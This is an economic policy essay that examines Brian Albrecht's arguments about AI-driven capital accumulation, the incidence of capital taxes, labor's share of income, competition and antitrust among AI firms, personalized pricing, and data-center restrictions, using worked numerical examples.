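Capital can grow without bound only if the return on one more machine always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however much capital there is. Albrecht supposes that AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and that savers require 3%. A $100 machine must then earn $33 a year to cover both, so the return on capital must stay above 33% for growth to continue.

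With the standard production function and an elasticity of 2, the clearest case, accumulation stops when capital's share of income equals the floor divided by the hurdle. The table gives the result for Albrecht's hurdle and for one with 10% depreciation, a more usual rate for equipment.

| Floor under the return on capital | Final capital share, 13% hurdle | Final capital share, 33% hurdle |
|---|---|---|
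| 10% | 77% | 30% |
| 20% | 100% | 61% |
| 30% | 100% | 91% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

Depreciation can determine whether Albrecht's second or third scenario occurs. But even the second could leave workers with only 9% of income, which is little reassurance to people who fear they will get nothing.

A better reply than the one Albrecht gives is that heavy depreciation would restrain inequality even if capital's share of gross income became very large. If machines must earn 33% and lose 30% of their value, then $30 of every $33 they earn replaces lost value. With a capital share of 91%, owners would be left with about 8% of output after depreciation, slightly less than the workers' 9%.

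All this assumes the hurdle stays at 33%. Albrecht expects such a high figure because machines become obsolete. Physical decay might reduce a machine's value by 5% each year, but the arrival of better models could reduce it by another 20–30%. Trammell and Patel also cite 30% depreciation for GPUs, the chips that run AI, though they use it to show how quickly investors could move capital abroad by buying replacements there.

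However, machines become obsolete because new ones are better or cheaper, which also makes capital easier to accumulate. Suppose a robot costs $100 today, an identical one will cost $75 next year, and 5% of robots wear out each year. The owner needs to earn $3 for waiting, $25 for the fall in price and almost $4 for wear, or about $32. If the robot adds only $20 a year to output, nobody buys it. But two years later, when the price has fallen to $56, the owner still needs to earn 32% of the price, which is now only about $18 a year, so the same robot is worth buying.

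If prices keep falling like this, any floor above zero will eventually be high enough. If they stop falling, obsolescence ends and the hurdle drops to 8%, the sum of wear and impatience. Either way, obsolescence does not set a permanent 33% hurdle. Albrecht considers robots that make investment cheaper, but a footnote to his model caps the gain at one unit of capital for each unit of output saved. Falling machine prices raise the gain above that cap. Trammell points out in a later Forethought paper on labor as a luxury that capital goods have already become significantly cheaper relative to consumption goods in recent decades.

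Obsolescence does hold back accumulation when a new machine takes business from an old one without producing anything more, as a slightly faster trading program might. Albrecht's brief remark that capital could run short of land or energy is a stronger objection, because better machines do not create more land. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources account for only about 5% of global income today, and they expect that resources won't become a serious bottleneck for a long time.

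### Who bears the tax

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers even if Trammell and Patel were right about labor's share. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they save less when the government raises the tax. Capital becomes scarcer, and the pre-tax return rises until savers again receive what they want. Firms pay that higher return, and since competition leaves them no spare profit, wages must fall.

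How far wages fall depends on capital's share of firms' costs. Suppose the fraction of capital income that owners keep falls by 1%, say from 80 cents on the dollar to 79.2. The pre-tax return must then rise by about 1%. If capital accounts for 40% of costs, total costs rise by 0.4%, and wages, which make up the other 60%, must fall by about 0.67% to offset this. If capital accounts for 70% of costs, wages must fall by about 2.3%. In general, the percentage fall in wages is the capital share divided by the labor share, so the same tax change lowers wages more as capital's share grows.

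Albrecht adds that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them. In this formula, easier substitution affects wages only insofar as it has raised capital's share, but it directly increases the amount of capital lost. At a 40% capital share, the same tax change reduces capital per worker by 0.8% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 3.3% if it is 2.

The formula also treats everything a machine earns as taxable, but income taxes usually let owners deduct depreciation. On Albrecht's own figures, only 3 of the 33 percentage points that the machine must earn are then taxable, so the cost of capital rises by about 0.09% instead of 1%. At a 70% capital share, wages fall by about 0.2% instead of 2.3%. An annual tax of 1% on the value of capital, with no such deduction, would raise the return the machine must earn from 33% to 34% and cut wages by about 2% at a 40% capital share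 and 7% at a 70% share.

The government could pay the revenue out to workers. If capital were previously untaxed, a small tax would raise about as much as workers lost in wages. Workers as a group would break even, and low earners would gain if everyone received the same payment. But compensating workers becomes harder as the tax rises, because the stock of capital shrinks. Suppose the tax is already 20%, owners cannot deduct depreciation and the elasticity is 2. At a 40% capital share, raising the tax to 20.8% eventually brings in only about 33 cents for each dollar of lost wages. At a 70% share, the same increase reduces revenue. Albrecht's warning is well founded if savers respond this strongly.

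Albrecht presents a flat supply curve for capital as a benchmark. He says it could slope upward if machines become more expensive to build as investment expands, or downward if people become more patient as they get richer. If people saved the same amount whatever the return, owners would bear all of a capital tax and wages would not change.

He also analyzes a flat tax, whereas Trammell and Patel propose a progressive one. If the tax falls only on great fortunes, smaller savers who still earn 3% after tax could supply the capital that the rich no longer provide. The pre-tax return would not have to rise, and ownership would spread, as Trammell and Patel want. But they warn that large investors earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies closed to the public, so some growth would probably be lost.

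Albrecht extends his result to the zero-labor economy, but it no longer follows there. In that economy the return on capital stays above what savers require, so a tax can take part of it without stopping accumulation. If machines earn 10% after depreciation and savers require 3%, a 50% tax on that income leaves savers 5%, so they keep accumulating. Owners bear the tax, but growth slows. In a standard model it falls from about 7% a year to 2%, and after 30 years the economy is less than a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would be "much more inefficient than today" but think it is still worthwhile. An international agreement could stop owners from moving capital to countries with lower taxes, but as Albrecht points out, it could not make them save.

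### Taxing consumption or land instead

Albrecht, crediting the economist Basil Halperin, notes that governments could instead tax consumption or a fixed resource such as land. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalize saving. Suppose someone has $100, can earn 10% by waiting a year, and faces a 25% sales tax. The money buys $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still yields 10%. A 50% tax on the return would cut that yield to 5%.

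Trammell and Patel added a similar point to their essay five days before Albrecht's reply. They recognize that taxing consumption can equalize how much people can spend, but they still want to tax capital because a flat consumption tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, in a few hands. They also worry that the rich would delay their spending until a government lowered the rate. A consumption tax raises nothing from profits while owners reinvest them, so the revenue could arrive long after workers need it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that traditional tax bases may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

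Taxing land avoids both main problems with taxing capital, since owners can neither move land abroad nor respond by producing less of it. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns. Trammell and Patel put the limit for natural resources at around 5% of income for now, though it is higher if urban land counts. That could fund public services or a modest payment to everyone, but not replace most wages. A capital tax is therefore not the only way to support incomes in an automated economy, although it may be needed to stop wealth from becoming concentrated.

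### The record of the labor share

Albrecht later told Seufert that labor's share of income "has remained basically the same for centuries". This is defensible for the period before about 1980. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in developed countries has historically fluctuated between 20% and 40%, and Keynes remarked on its stability in 1939.

Albrecht's remark does not describe the past four decades. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official US figures for labor's share of 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. By mid-2026 the official figure was 52.8%. Main Street Independent (2026) reports a different measure, employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, which stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first full year below 50% in records that go back to 1929. The remark is also hard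 to reconcile with Albrecht's own essay on horses, which suggested that the economy might already be in a phase where labor's share falls while demand for labor grows.

Some of the decline in labor's share of income may come from how statisticians measure income. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick argue that changes in tax policy may have produced much of it, partly by encouraging companies whose profits pass straight to their owners, who can then report pay for their work as profit (Noahpinion, *roundup 86 unintended consequences*). Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn’t over* calculates that labor receives 54% of gross income but 64.3% after subtracting depreciation, though even the second figure is low by historical standards. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng date the start of the decline to just after the Second World War and link it to the rise of intellectual property, according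 to the World Economic Forum's *Is the US labour share as constant as we thought?* (2016).

The causes matter for Albrecht's argument because he says an elasticity above 1 is something "we don't see in the data". Economists quoted by Leiter Reports (2026) found falling labor shares in countries including Germany, Japan, China and India. The falls were generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheaper fastest, which is what an elasticity above 1 would produce. A study of 16 advanced countries over two centuries, summarized by Marginal Revolution (2025), finds that machinery substitutes for labor while buildings complement it, which could reconcile this pattern with the low estimates for capital as a whole. An average across both kinds of capital may therefore be a poor guide to AI, which runs on machinery.

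Workers can gain even as their share of income falls. Tabarrok (2026) calculates in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* that if AI raised annual growth from 2% to 5% for ten years, labor's share could fall from 60% to about 45% without reducing total labor income below what it would have been. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) finds almost the same numbers in an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, where output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than without AI and labor's share is 45.2%. Labor income in that scenario is the same as it would be without AI, but capital income is about 81% higher.

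Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling labor share has helped raise wages. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share. Automation reduces the share but can raise output per hour by a larger percentage. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above the wage-maximizing level in all 12 industrialized countries they study. For the US, they estimate that a 1% fall in labor's share would raise the average wage by about 2.4%, and they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labor's share.

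These estimates support Albrecht's distinction between labor's share and workers' pay, but they depend on the unit used to measure capital, because the formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work. With US capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and the same fitted parameter, the formula implies that a falling labor share reduces wages. Autor and Kausik also caution that some workers may lose even when the average wage rises, and that their result does not hold if labor's share falls because companies have gained market power.

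Recent figures give some reason to take that last possibility seriously. Gregory Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, told Roytburg that AI has so far mainly increased concentration among firms. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. Employee compensation rose 2.6%, which Daco described as "flat to slight contraction" after inflation.

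## Competition among AI firms, antitrust and the regulation of prices and computing

Albrecht's arguments about jobs rely on competition, because cheaper AI expands output only if firms pass their savings on in lower prices. He expects AI companies to face enough competition for this to happen. ICLE's undisclosed funding matters here because AI companies have a direct interest in how strictly governments enforce antitrust law.

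### DeepSeek and the price of chips

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with AI models that nearly matched the best American ones and had apparently cost very little to train. Albrecht responded that February in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU had warned the previous summer that firms might restrict "key inputs" for AI, such as specialized chips. Albrecht thinks they misread the market, because a high price for one input gives everyone else a reason to find alternatives. If a model can run on a $1,000 consumer processor instead of a $40,000 specialized chip, the maker of the specialized chip loses pricing power. He adds that when a technology is changing fast, regulators are least able to predict what will help.

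Some of Albrecht's figures need correcting. He puts Nvidia's gross margin on AI chips above 90% and its market value at $2 trillion. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of about 75% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, when its market value was roughly $3 trillion. His figure of $5 million for DeepSeek's computing costs is close to the company's own estimate of $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. But that estimate covers only the final training run of one model, not the earlier research and experiments.

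DeepSeek also needed Nvidia to train that model, though it used fewer chips. It used a version of Nvidia's chips made for China to comply with US export limits. Using fewer chips per task can increase the total demand for chips, through the same scale effect that Albrecht relies on for jobs. Suppose a task needs only a tenth of the chip time it did before, and its price therefore falls to a tenth. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as many tasks and total chip time triples. If it is 0.5, chip time falls by two-thirds. Nvidia's gross margin was still 73% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its market value passed $5 trillion that month. Albrecht did not say when Nvidia's pricing power should weaken, but DeepSeek did not weaken it quickly.

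Albrecht says that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, argued in the New York Times that DeepSeek's breakthrough showed the dangers of entrenched monopolies. He replies that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the incumbents were as entrenched as she says. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) makes a case similar to Khan's. It notes that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were all startups, while Google had a chatbot two years before ChatGPT and held it back, possibly to protect its search business.

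Albrecht's reply shows that a company could catch up with the incumbents, but not that an American startup could do so independently of them, because DeepSeek developed inside a Chinese hedge fund, largely beyond their influence. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how closely American startups are tied to the large technology companies. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other startups. In October 2024, OpenAI required its new investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

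Albrecht accepts that regulators should stop incumbents from using their market power to "squash emerging alternatives before they can mature". In 2024, the FTC was examining investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. In remarks that year, reproduced in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on the FTC’s AI Investigation*, he said that an unusual arrangement gets no "special immunity", but that agencies should treat investments and partnerships more leniently. He also suggested that the FTC had made investments more attractive, because large companies expected it to challenge acquisitions.

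### Scale and rivalry

Korinek and Vipra expect concentration mainly because of the cost structure of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Training one is very expensive, but running it for another customer is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and each customer costs $50 to serve. A company with 10 million customers has an average cost of $150, and one with 100 million has an average cost of $60, so the larger company can profit at a price that would lose the smaller one money. One model can also do many kinds of work, which extends the advantage across industries.

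They cite a 2023 study by Cottier, which found that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the $130 million that Google's Gemini Ultra cost in 2023 would grow to nearly $4 billion by 2026, although they warn that such growth cannot continue forever.

Their evidence from 2024 nevertheless shows fierce competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such low prices benefit customers but don't allow companies to recover what they spent on training. Competition could therefore lead to concentration later if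 it drives out every company without another source of money.

That had not happened by late 2026. ICLE's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, by a colleague of Albrecht's, describes OpenAI as the most visible leader among consumers and Anthropic as apparently ahead among businesses. Those two and Google had the strongest public models, while the best models that anyone could download were Chinese and some months behind. This is more rivalry than Korinek and Vipra's cost argument alone would suggest. But all three leaders were already among the top four labs in November 2024, so newcomers have followed but not displaced them.

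Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may help followers keep up because it saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce those outputs. Followers that depend on distillation can limit what the leaders charge, as Albrecht would expect, but could not easily take over if the leaders stopped paying for new models.

Legal scholars disagree about what antitrust authorities should do. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues that some monopoly profit may be needed to reward innovation, so intervention could eventually raise prices. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for intervention so far. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, worries that companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems will use that power to take over AI services. Competition among chatbots does little to address this concern. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate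 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024, when the labs that bought them were competing hard.

### What the Meta case implies for AI

Antitrust cases often depend on market definition, which means deciding which products compete with each other. Courts commonly imagine one company that controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it would profit from a small price rise. If the company charges $10 and earns $6 on each sale, a 5% rise increases its earnings per sale to $6.50. The rise is profitable only if the company loses less than about 7.7% of its sales. If it would lose more, the market must also include the products customers would switch to.

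The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined a market for "personal social networking" that included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small service MeWe but excluded TikTok and YouTube, arguing that people use those two for entertainment. Judge James Boasberg rejected this definition in November 2025. In *Let's Learn From Meta's Antitrust Case What Not To Do With AI*, published by RealClearMarkets, Albrecht welcomed the ruling because it relied on how people actually behave. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, more users went to TikTok than to any other platform. When economists paid people to use Facebook less, those people turned most often to YouTube.

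Albrecht infers that cases about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, or about cloud providers' deals with AI companies, would fail if the FTC built them the way it built its case against Meta. He is right that a market defined by what chatbots are "for" would soon be out of date. But in the Meta case, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the decision. An agency that challenges a merger when it happens has to show only that the merger "may substantially lessen competition". The ruling therefore gives agencies a reason to act early, when Albrecht thinks they are most likely to misjudge the market. The FTC had reviewed both of Meta's acquisitions when they happened and allowed them.

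The evidence from social media applies better to AI models than to computing. Someone whose chatbot goes down can open another within seconds, and many software developers can send their requests to a different model without much work. An outage at OpenAI would therefore show which products its customers regard as substitutes. A company that has filled a data center with Nvidia's chips and written its software for them cannot switch so quickly. Export controls come closer to a useful experiment, because they cut Chinese companies off from the best chips for years. DeepSeek responded by using a weaker Nvidia chip for that model, which suggests that Nvidia then had few close substitutes.

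Evidence of switching can also mislead when the seller already charges a monopoly price. Suppose a chip costs $2,000 to make, and buyers start to find an inferior alternative attractive once the chip's price reaches $20,000. A monopolist would charge just under $20,000, and a further 5% rise would drive many buyers to the alternative. The two products would look like close competitors, even though nobody would buy the alternative if the chip sold at a competitive price. Lawyers call the mistake of treating them as close competitors the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about DuPont's packaging film.

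### Albrecht's test for competition

In "How to Spot a Monopoly", published in Works in Progress in December 2025, Albrecht prefers to test for competition by whether customers move to the more productive companies. He rejects market concentration as a measure because a market can become concentrated when the best companies grow at the expense of worse ones. He also rejects markups because high prices may be the reward for an earlier investment, as with Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drugs.

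The Olley-Pakes decomposition measures whether more productive firms have larger market shares. It subtracts the simple average of firms' productivity from the average weighted by market share. Suppose one firm has a productivity of 10 and another has 20, so the simple average is 15. If each has half the market, the weighted average is also 15 and the difference is zero. If the more productive firm has 80% of the market, the weighted average is 18 and the difference is 3. If the less productive firm has 80%, the difference is −3, which suggests that something is preventing the more productive firm from growing.

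Albrecht's best example is the American telephone industry. While AT&T bought almost all its equipment from its own subsidiary, efficient factories could not win business from inefficient ones. In 1974, the correlation between a factory's efficiency and its share of production was 0.01. After regulators and courts opened the market, the correlation rose to 0.28 by 1980 and 0.35 in 1981.

The measure works less well for a company that became dominant because it was the best. If the better firm in the example has 98% of the market instead of 80%, the difference rises to 4.8. If its rival then closes, the difference falls to zero, although the dominant firm's position has hardly changed. The measure also cannot detect companies that never entered because an incumbent bought them or denied them chips, which is the kind of harm Albrecht says regulators should prevent. He also acknowledges that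 the data are rarely available. For AI companies, someone would first have to decide how to measure productivity when models improve every few months and some are free.

### Personalized pricing

Personalized pricing means charging customers different prices based on data about them. Several US states have considered banning it, and Albrecht opposed a ban in a Financial Times article that he discussed with Seufert. He starts with coupons, which let a shop sell to people who won't pay its usual price without lowering the price for everyone. Only customers who take the trouble to cut out the coupons pay less. A discount sent directly to the right customer does the same thing without the wasted effort.

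His argument holds only in some cases. In the table, a product costs $4 to make and has two possible buyers. The seller with personalized prices charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay.

| | Buyers would pay $10 and $6 | Buyers would pay $10 and $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable single price | $10 | $8 |
| Units sold at a single price | 1 | 2 |
| Profit at a single price | $6 | $8 |
| Buyers' gain at a single price | $0 | $2 |
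| Units sold at personalized prices | 2 | 2 |
| Profit at personalized prices | $8 | $10 |
| Buyers' gain at personalized prices | $0 | $0 |

If one buyer would pay up to $10 and another up to $6, personalized pricing adds a sale worth $2 more than it costs. If the second buyer would instead pay up to $8, it adds no sale and only moves $2 from the first buyer to the seller. A ban on personalized prices would then let both buyers pay $8, although Albrecht told Seufert that nobody believes a ban on coupons would give everyone the coupon price. The seller could describe its personalized prices as a $10 list price with a $2 coupon for one customer, but neither buyer would pay less than the $8 both would pay under a ban. The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) lists this tactic of raising the base price and then offering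 discounts.

An article in The Sling objects that even the added sale doesn't benefit the buyer, since someone who pays $6 for a product worth $6 to them is no better off. That is true in the table, but real sellers rarely know exactly what a customer would pay, and most have competitors. Suppose two shops sell the product, and a customer would pay $1 extra to use the nearer one. If both can quote her a personal price, the farther shop will go as low as $4 to win her, so the nearer shop can charge her at most $5. If each shop had to charge everyone the same price, the farther shop might not compete for her, because it would have to give its loyal customers the same low price.

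Albrecht says his own theoretical research shows that price discrimination between competing firms can maximize consumers' gains. In *Fine Print for Every Price*, however, Gilman (2026), another of Albrecht's colleagues, cites work by Rhodes and Zhou in which personalized pricing helps consumers under some conditions and harms them under others. Gilman also describes a study of a European ride-hailing platform by Buchholz and colleagues. Compared with uniform prices, personalized prices made 62.5% of customers better off and expanded the market by up to 7.6%. But customers as a group lost slightly, because the platform charged much more to those least sensitive to price.

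Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to personal data. In one study of the grocery service Instacart, shoppers saw the same eggs at prices from $3.99 to $4.79. Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, notes that the study's organizers found no evidence that the prices depended on who the shopper was, and thinks Instacart was running randomized experiments. He adds that consumers never prefer a stable price to random prices with the same average, because they can buy more when the price is low. But a household that buys one carton of eggs whatever the price gains nothing from the variation, and the average may change because sellers run these tests to find more profitable prices.

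Critics also object on grounds of fairness. Hepner (2026) told the Senate that companies can use personal information to detect need or "even desperation" and set prices accordingly. The Consumer Federation of America cites a 2015 ProPublica report that people in ZIP codes with an Asian majority paid more for test preparation. A researcher interviewed by Brandeis University says an algorithm might charge a poor single mother with two jobs more because she has no time to compare prices. This undercuts the common defense that price discrimination favors the poor. It does when poorer customers are more sensitive to price, but not when they are too busy to shop around.

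Albrecht accepts that society might tolerate some waste for fairness, and notes that companies already hold back because customers get angry. He considers "surveillance pricing" a term meant to scare people. But a customer may not want a grocer to know about her pregnancy or debts even if she gets a discount. Albrecht's comparison with paper coupons doesn't address this privacy objection, because a paper coupon requires no file on the customer.

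The FTC's 2026 proposal is milder than a ban. It says companies that personalize prices should disclose this and explain which data they use, where consumers reasonably expect prices not to depend on their personal data. Gilman reports that Albrecht replied that disclosure can change how customers behave and so reduce the benefits. This is plausible, since a customer who learns that others pay less may leave. But if she leaves because she can now find a better price, that is a benefit of disclosure. Albrecht himself says that how much transparency consumers should have is a legitimate question about algorithmic pricing.

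### Taxes and bans on computing

Albrecht's worry that governments will respond to job losses by holding back productivity also leads him to oppose taxes or bans on data centers and computing. Public opinion has moved toward such restrictions. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported in July that a moratorium on data centers was becoming mainstream among Democrats. In September the Republican governor of Texas declared a moratorium on new permits, according to Stratechery's *The End of Jensen* (2026), which puts the state's share of planned US capacity for 2030 at more than 25%.

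Albrecht's objection is strongest against a tax meant to save jobs, because such a tax makes everything produced with AI more expensive, including goods whose production employs people. The objection is weaker where a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills or keeps them awake. Price theory supports charging the owner for this harm, since otherwise companies will build too many data centers in the wrong places. According to ProMarket's summary of her argument, Sarah Kreps recommends that local officials negotiate for better terms instead of rejecting data center proposals.

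A moratorium would also affect competition among AI companies. If nobody can build new data centers, growing demand raises the price of existing computing power, and its owners collect the increase. A new lab would have to rent from them or go without. Even someone who shares Khan's view of the technology giants therefore has a reason to oppose a moratorium, as Albrecht does.
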